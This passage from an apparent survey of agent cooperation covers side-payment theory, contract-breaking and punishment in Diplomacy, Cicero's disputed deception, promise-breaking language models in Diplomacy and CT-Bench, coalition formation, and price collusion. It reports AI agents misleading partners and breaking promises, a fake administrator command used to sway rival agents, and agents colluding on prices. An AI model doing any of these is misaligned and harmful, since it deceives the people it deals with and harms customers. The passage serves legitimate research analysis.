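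### When every player can make offers

The theorem also depends on who may propose. In *Endogenous games and mechanisms* (2005), Jackson and Wilkie let all players make binding promises of payment before a game, without needing the others' consent. They show that the outcome can be inefficient even if everyone knows all the payoffs and making promises is free.

Suppose two robots can each repair one of two lifts, at a cost of 12 to the robot that does the work. The first repair is worth 10 to each robot and the second another 7 to each:

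| | B repairs | B does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **A repairs** | 5, 5 | −2, 10 |
| **A does nothing** | 10, −2 | 0, 0 |

Repairing both lifts gives the highest total, 10. Suppose A promises to pay B 3 for a repair and does nothing itself. B gets 1 by repairing and 0 otherwise, so it repairs one lift, and A gets 7. The total falls to 8, but A is better off than if they had both done the work.

B cannot prevent this with promises of its own. A can cancel any payments B has promised by promising to hand them back, and then add its own offer of 3. B can do the same to A. Each robot can therefore secure 7, but no outcome is worth 14 in total, so at least one robot always wants to change its offer. Binding agreements do not help here, as with the three robots and one crate, because someone can always make a better offer.

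Under the contract rules, A would need B's consent, and B could make no offers of its own. A would propose that both robots make repairs and that B pay A almost 5. B would accept, because without a contract neither robot would do any work and B would get 0. The total would be 10, and A would get nearly all of it.

Outcomes depend on payoffs as well as rules. The tactic from the lift example fails in the crate problem, because A would have to pay B more than 3 to carry alone and would keep less than 2. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that two players who take turns making offers can be more efficient, in a certain sense, than two who make offers simultaneously.

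## From 2022: agents that make agreements in natural language

The contracts in the previous section are enforced programs or formulas, but people mostly make agreements in ordinary language, often with nothing to enforce them. The board game Diplomacy became the first large test of whether AI agents could handle such agreements, because it involves all three of the modeller's choices at once.

Seven players, each a European power on the eve of the First World War, compete to control a majority of the regions called supply centres. Only one player can win, but two neighbours both gain if they attack a third together, and a unit can support another player's attack. The players negotiate in private before each turn. They then submit their orders simultaneously, and no rule makes them keep their promises.

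### Contracts, deviators and punishment

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, took agents that could play Diplomacy only without communicating and added a simple negotiation protocol that does not use natural language. A contract between agents $i$ and $j$ is a pair $(R_i,R_j)$, where $R_i$ is the set of actions that the contract allows $i$ to take next turn. In one version, the only contract agents can make is peace, under which neither agent may attack the other or help anyone else do so. In the other, agents propose complete sets of orders for both sides, and they have a deal if both then choose the same proposal.

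An agent decides what to propose by simulating the next turn under many possible contracts and estimating each side's chance of winning. It compares the contracts using the Nash bargaining solution, with these chances as the payoffs.

When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as silent ones if they agreed on full orders, and up to 1.56 times as often if they could only agree on peace. The silent players, who were not party to any contract, won less often as a result.

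Kramár and colleagues then let agents break their contracts. The most effective contract-breaker, the "conditional deviator", signs a contract, assumes that its partner will keep it, and looks for its own best move, even if that move breaks the contract. Conditional deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

One defence is to stop negotiating with any agent that has broken a contract. This reduced the deviators' advantage and sometimes removed it. A stronger defence is to punish them. If $V_i$ is the punishing agent's chance of winning and $V_j$ the deviator's, the punisher chooses the action that maximises

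$$V_i-\alpha V_j,$$

with $\alpha=1$ in the experiments. Suppose one move would leave the punisher with a 20% chance and the deviator with 30%, and another would leave them with 17% and 10%. The punisher chooses the second, because 0.17 − 0.10 is more than 0.20 − 0.30. It gives up 3 percentage points to take 20 from the deviator. When most players punished in this way, conditional deviators won less often than the punishers.

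Kramár and colleagues tuned a smarter deviator to break its contracts only when the immediate gain was large and the other players were too weak to retaliate. Against six punishers, it kept at least 99.7% of its contracts and won only 1.0 to 1.7% more often than they did. Under the peace protocol, it typically broke a contract around turn 82, in games that lasted about 101 turns. It won about 53% of the games in which it did so, although part of that success must come from choosing moments when it was already strong.

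Punishment therefore led agents to keep nearly all their agreements without an outside enforcer, but only because the researchers had built agents that punish even when doing so hurts their own results. An agent free to learn might stop punishing, or start breaking agreements itself. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of punishers was close to an equilibrium but not at one, and suggested that playing repeatedly against the same opponents could strengthen the incentive to cooperate.

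### How Cicero connected its messages to its plans

In the same year, researchers at Meta entered a program called Cicero in an online league where people negotiate in English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe a language model joined to a separate planner. The link between them is an *intent*, a set of orders for Cicero and for the player it is talking to. Cicero works as follows:

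1. It predicts every player's orders from the board and from the conversations it has had.
2. It chooses its own best orders, given those predictions.
3. It selects the orders it would like the other player to give, from among those the player might plausibly accept.
4. The language model writes a message that fits both sets of orders.
5. Filters remove messages that are nonsense, contradict the plan or would hurt Cicero's prospects.

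It repeats the process whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays its latest plan.

The predictions have to allow for people who neither play perfectly nor always mean what they say. Cicero assumes that player $i$ chooses a policy $\pi_i$ to maximise

$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda D_{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i).$$

Here $\tau_i$ is what people in that position usually do after such a conversation, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far $\pi_i$ departs from it. Cicero predicts that the player will behave much as people usually do if $\lambda$ is large, and will do whatever benefits them most if it is small. A promise changes $\tau_i$, so it affects the prediction, but Cicero gives it less weight if the player would gain a lot by breaking it.

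Before filtering, experts judged 93% of Cicero's messages consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a version that was given the board state but no intents.

Cicero played 40 games against 82 people, who did not know a program was taking part. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than once. The games allowed five minutes of negotiation per turn, which may have helped hide its occasional mistakes.

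### Did Cicero deceive people?

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it spoke to. Andrew Goff, a member of the team posting as MetaAI_Official, said in an online Q&A that Cicero only ever "lied" by accident. Peter Park, who led a 2024 review of deception by AI systems, disagreed, telling Courthouse News, "We found many examples of Cicero systematically deceiving the human players." In one of the review's examples, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then assured England of its support there.

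Cicero's design means that both sides can be partly right. Cicero based each message on its current plan, so it did not need to invent a false one. But it could change the plan after any message, and nothing required it to tell a partner that an earlier promise no longer held. Levesque and colleagues had made that duty to inform central to joint commitment. One filter also blocked messages that would lower Cicero's expected score, such as a warning to a player it was about to attack. Cicero could therefore badly mislead a partner even if each message matched its plan when sent.

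Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured how often this happened. They ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero, and compared the orders that players announced with those they submitted. They counted a broken commitment whenever an announced order was missing from the final ones:

| Sender and receiver | Messages with a broken commitment |
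|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% |

By this measure, Cicero broke its word less often than people did. The measure is rough, because only about half of the cases the software flagged were real, and the software missed promises of a general alliance. It also can't distinguish a planned betrayal from a change of mind. The results make "master of deception", another of Park's descriptions, look exaggerated, but a low average rate doesn't refute particular examples of deception.

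The people in these games knew that some opponents were programs and were more suspicious of them. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They also lied to Cicero more, in about 5% of their messages to it compared with 2% of their messages to each other. Honest agents may get less cooperation just because people know they are programs.

### Did talk or tactics win the games?

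Copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games in Wongkamjan and colleagues' study. They held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win. Cicero still clearly outplayed the human players, but the number of wins alone exaggerates its advantage.

To test whether communication helped Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games among copies of it. In each game, three copies could send messages and four were silent. Some of the copies that sent messages used ordinary English, some could send only messages about moves, and some sent random messages from old games. The best form of communication added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, with a margin of error that included zero. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres.

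Cicero was less persuasive than human players. Before players talked, the researchers recorded what each one intended to do, and they counted a suggestion as successful if it changed the recipient's orders. People succeeded with 21.1% of their suggestions to other people, and Cicero with 10.9%. Jonathan May, who co-wrote the study, told USC Viterbi in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero was good because it "knows what moves to make".

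This is fairly strong evidence that most of Cicero's wins came from tactics. The 180 games are weaker evidence about the value of talk in general, because copies of one program may already predict each other well without talking. Kramár and colleagues' agents gained a great deal from negotiating, but their contracts were binding and specified exact orders.

### Diplomacy without special training

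Cicero learned from more than 40,000 games with recorded conversations. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, instead gave general-purpose language models a written description of the board and let them play. For four models, they checked whether promises matched the next set of orders, using GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows how often the models broke each kind of promise:

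| Model | Stay neutral | Not attack | Attack together | Support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 19% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral Small | 23% | 29% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 25% | 34% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi K2 | 30% | 49% | 62% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues call these failures betrayals and suggest that the models keep the promises that require the least sacrifice. Part of the pattern probably has a simpler explanation. An agent can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but it has to write a correct order to support another unit, and the models often got such orders wrong. The sample was small, with eight games per model, and repeated judgements of the same messages agreed only moderately. These percentages are shares of promises, while Cicero's are shares of all messages, so the two are not comparable.

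Communication did not always help the stronger players. OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points on the study's scale when nobody could communicate. When everybody could, its lead was only 0.65 points, which was not statistically significant. Duffy and colleagues suspect that good relations made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found that the older model o1 also did much worse once negotiation began, while DeepSeek-R1 showed no significant decline. The paper suggests that o1 was overwhelmed by the volume of messages.

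Communicating in natural language also gave agents a new way to attack each other. In one test, an isolated player tried to win over six opponents, all controlled by Mistral Small. Including a fake administrator command in its messages shifted their attitudes more than twice as far as any argument, apology or lie did. An agent that reads its rivals' messages needs to treat them as claims and not as instructions. This problem does not arise with fixed protocols such as Kramár and colleagues'.

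Most of this research looks at who wins. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) instead classifies the tactics that people and language models use in their messages, and relates them to success in the game.

### Paying for a partner's moves

Diplomacy is too complicated to show exactly how much harm a broken promise does. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues built a much smaller test, CT-Bench, for *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (July 2026). Two players, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. A player uses one chip of a square's colour to enter it. Red has 14 red chips, Blue has 14 blue ones, and each has two green ones for the start and goal squares. A player scores 20 points for reaching the goal plus 5 for every chip it has left, or nothing if it doesn't reach the goal.

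On 20 of the 80 boards, each player can reach the goal alone. On another 20, each needs two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, Red can reach it alone but Blue needs Red's help.

In the main version of the game, players promise to pay for some of each other's later moves because they cannot swap chips directly, and nothing enforces these promises. Suppose each has promised to pay for two moves, and Red makes its two moves first. If Red then keeps its promise and both take the shortest route, each finishes with 10 chips and scores 70. If Red refuses to pay, it finishes with 12 chips and scores 80, while Blue is stranded and scores 0.

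Wyse and colleagues tested six language models, each playing against a copy of itself, and told each to maximise its own score. On average, 32% of the promised payments failed when they fell due. The failure rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models. Some players failed to pay because they had run out of chips, so not every failure was a decision to cheat.

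The researchers then let players negotiate a contract before the first move. They tried three forms:

- **Coded tile contract.** The players discuss which squares they will pay for, and another language model, the judge, turns the result into a structured list. If both accept it, a program transfers each chip at the right moment. A player that can't pay scores 0.
- **Natural-language contract.** The players discuss the same question, but their conversation itself is the contract. At every turn the judge reads it and decides whether it covers the proposed move.
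- **Coded points contract.** The players agree how many points, up to 20, each will give the other on reaching the goal. A program transfers them at the end.

Each contract adds to the game without replacing the unenforced promises, which players can still make. The table gives averages over the six models and all 80 boards, except for the last column, which covers only the boards where Blue depends on Red. Joint reward is a share of the highest possible total:

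| Contract | Joint reward | Both reached the goal | Both did better than alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 60% | 0% |
| Coded tiles | 0.89 | 79% | 6% |
| Natural language | 0.75 | 57% | 9% |
| Coded points | 0.78 | 62% | 10% |

Coded tile contracts produced the only clear improvement in joint reward, almost entirely in three models that had done badly without contracts. The smaller Qwen model's reward rose from 0.52 to 0.82, the larger one's from 0.66 to 0.90 and GPT-4.1's from 0.72 to 0.88, while the rewards of the other three models barely changed.

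Contracts also helped less in a second version of the game, where players could swap chips on the spot. Coded tile contracts raised the joint reward only from 0.81 to 0.84. This fits the idea that binding agreements matter most when one side must act first and trust the other to follow.

### Why conversations made poor contracts

On the boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract and 79% with coded tiles. With natural-language contracts, both reached it in only 46% of games, even though the contracts were faithfully enforced.

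Poor enforcement does not seem to be the reason. The judge made only three mistakes in 1,155 moves it approved. The players did not agree to less, either, as both kinds of tile contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, or 1.3 for each player. Since each player needed help with two squares, most pairs had to make further promises during play.

Players with a coded contract proposed an average of 3.0 extra arrangements per game and accepted 1.4, while players with a natural-language contract proposed 1.4 and accepted 0.7. When players turned down an arrangement, they gave the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time if it was in natural language, compared with 74% if it was in code. Players with natural-language contracts apparently took a friendly conversation as proof that everything was settled. The list of squares in a coded contract makes it easier to see what is missing. Free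 conversation worked well in the GenCoord experiments described earlier, but there a program extracted an explicit plan from the conversation and checked that its parts fitted together.

The form of a contract also affected who gained. On boards where Blue depended on Red, coded tile contracts raised Blue's score by 68% and made no significant difference to Red's. About half of these contracts gave both players the same number of squares, although Red could have asked for more. Points contracts were often one-sided, and in 39% of these games only one player was promised anything. With GPT-4.1, Red secured a net 12.9 points when the players could see each other's position and chips, but only 5.1 when they couldn't, because Red then couldn't tell how much Blue needed its help.

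These results come from a small two-player game, so they provide no evidence about coalitions. Each model played only against itself, and only GPT-4.1 played each board more than once. A cheated player had no later game in which to retaliate. All six models are also much weaker than the best models of December 2026, which may detect gaps in a conversation that these models missed. The comparison between forms of contract is more likely to hold for newer models than the exact percentages are.

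### Language models that choose their own groups

When there are more than two agents, they may first have to settle who works with whom. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) treats this as a *hedonic game*, in which each agent's preferences depend only on which group it belongs to, not on how the others organise themselves. The three robots that each preferred a different partner were playing such a game.

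Guo and colleagues call a division into groups *Nash-stable* if no agent would rather move to another group or work alone. This definition covers only one agent's move at a time, whether or not the new group would accept that agent. Core stability, by contrast, depends on whether several agents would leave together.

A Nash-stable division may not exist. In one of the paper's examples, a strong agent is worth 0.85 alone and a weak one 0.25. Together they are worth 0.63, or about 0.32 each. The weak agent wants to join the strong one, and the strong one then wants to leave, so neither division is stable.

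The experiments used six agents, two each based on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, which formed groups to answer questions about mathematics, facts and logic. In each round one agent could change groups, until none wanted to or 30 rounds had passed. Under the paper's own protocol, Coalition-of-Thought, an agent compares two groups in five steps. It lists the members' abilities, looks for gaps and overlaps, estimates how well each group would do, considers how much effort coordinating would take, and then states its preference.

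| Method | Stable divisions | Same answer when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 41.8% | 64% |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 74% |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 86% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than perfect judgement. They derive a lower bound on the chance of a stable division,

$$p^{K}\,p_{\text{easy}}^{\,N-K}\,\gamma,$$

where $p$ is the chance that an agent answers a close question consistently, $K$ is the number of close questions out of $N$, $p_{\text{easy}}$ is the same chance for easy questions and $\gamma$ is the chance that consistent agents reach a stable division. With $p=0.86$, five close questions, ten easy ones at 0.98 and $\gamma=0.90$, the bound is about 35%. The observed rate of 73.2% is well above it, but this is a weak test, since the researchers estimated $\gamma$ from the same experiments.

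A more serious problem is that the researchers tested stability by asking the agents whether they wanted to move, and the answers conflict with their own formula for the value of a group. The formula averages the group's best score in each skill and subtracts $0.15k^{1.3}$ for a group of $k$ agents. The members then share the result equally. The weakest agent is worth about 0.51 alone. Even a pair with perfect scores in every skill would be worth only 0.63, or 0.32 each, and larger groups do worse. By this formula every agent should work alone, yet the average group had 2.1 members.

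The 73.2% therefore measures how often agents said they were content, not how often they had no better option. An agent that always answered "stay" would count as perfectly stable. The accuracy of the groups' answers rose from 72% with direct questions to 81% with Coalition-of-Thought. Stability fell as the number of agents grew, from 82.3% with four to 57.2% with ten. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent.

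### When competitors cooperate against customers

In all these experiments, cooperation counts as success. But if the agents are supposed to compete, their cooperation harms outsiders who rely on that competition.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices for rival firms in a simulated market. The agents could see past prices and sales but could not send each other messages, and nobody told them to collude. They still settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

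High prices alone do not prove that the agents had reached an understanding, since the agents might have failed to find the competitive price. But in their written reasoning, the agents referred to the danger of a price war. An agent that expects its rival to match any price cut has a reason not to cut its price, so high prices can be self-enforcing without a promise or contract.

Later experiments found similar behaviour in other settings. Ryan Lin and colleagues reported in 2024 that language-model agents selling several products could divide the market by concentrating on different products. In 2025, Kushal Agrawal and colleagues found that sellers in simulated auctions with several buyers and sellers colluded more when they could message each other. In February 2026, the company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending-machine business, had persuaded its competitors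 to agree on prices. These simulations show that banning communication would not be enough to prevent collusion, though they do not measure how often agents collude in real markets.

### One principal or several

A *principal* is the person or organisation that an agent acts for. Agents that act for the same principal face a common-payoff problem, however they divide the work. They may duplicate effort or misunderstand each other, but none of them has a legitimate reason to hold out for a better deal. Agents that act for different principals face a mixed-motive problem, even if they are copies of the same model.

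Which results count as good depends on whether one person owns both agents. In CT-Bench, Llama 4 Maverick achieved the highest joint reward without contracts, 0.97, which would be a good result for someone who owned both players. But in the version with immediate swaps, the two Llama models also accepted or proposed far more trades that brought them no benefit, despite instructions to be selfish. That would be a worse result for someone who had sent one of them to negotiate. Wyse and colleagues make the same point with the example of an agent that has access to its owner's bank account. The owner would not want it to accept a bad deal because the other side asked nicely.

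When the agents have different owners, the more relevant figure is how often both agents did better than they could have alone. On the boards where only Blue needed help, contracts raised this from 0% to at most 10%. The contracts mostly helped Blue and seldom gave Red's owner a reason to take part.

Most systems described first-hand resemble a team with one principal. Guo and colleagues cite several, including MetaGPT and ChatDev, in which language models take different roles in a single project. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its research tool uses a lead agent to divide a user's question among several others and combine their findings. Designers of such systems can assign the groups themselves, so they have little need for hedonic games or enforceable contracts. They have more use for the earlier work on teams, such as Tambe's rule for deciding which messages are worth sending.

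Agents that act for different people are also in use. Wyse and colleagues mention businesses that use agents for sales and customer support, and individuals who give everyday tasks to personal agents such as OpenClaw. These agents often deal with people or ordinary websites, but if a personal agent deals with a company's sales agent, the two act for different principals. An agent that someone can start and delete at will may have no lasting reputation to protect, so the threat of retaliation that restrained Kramár and colleagues' deviators may not restrain it.
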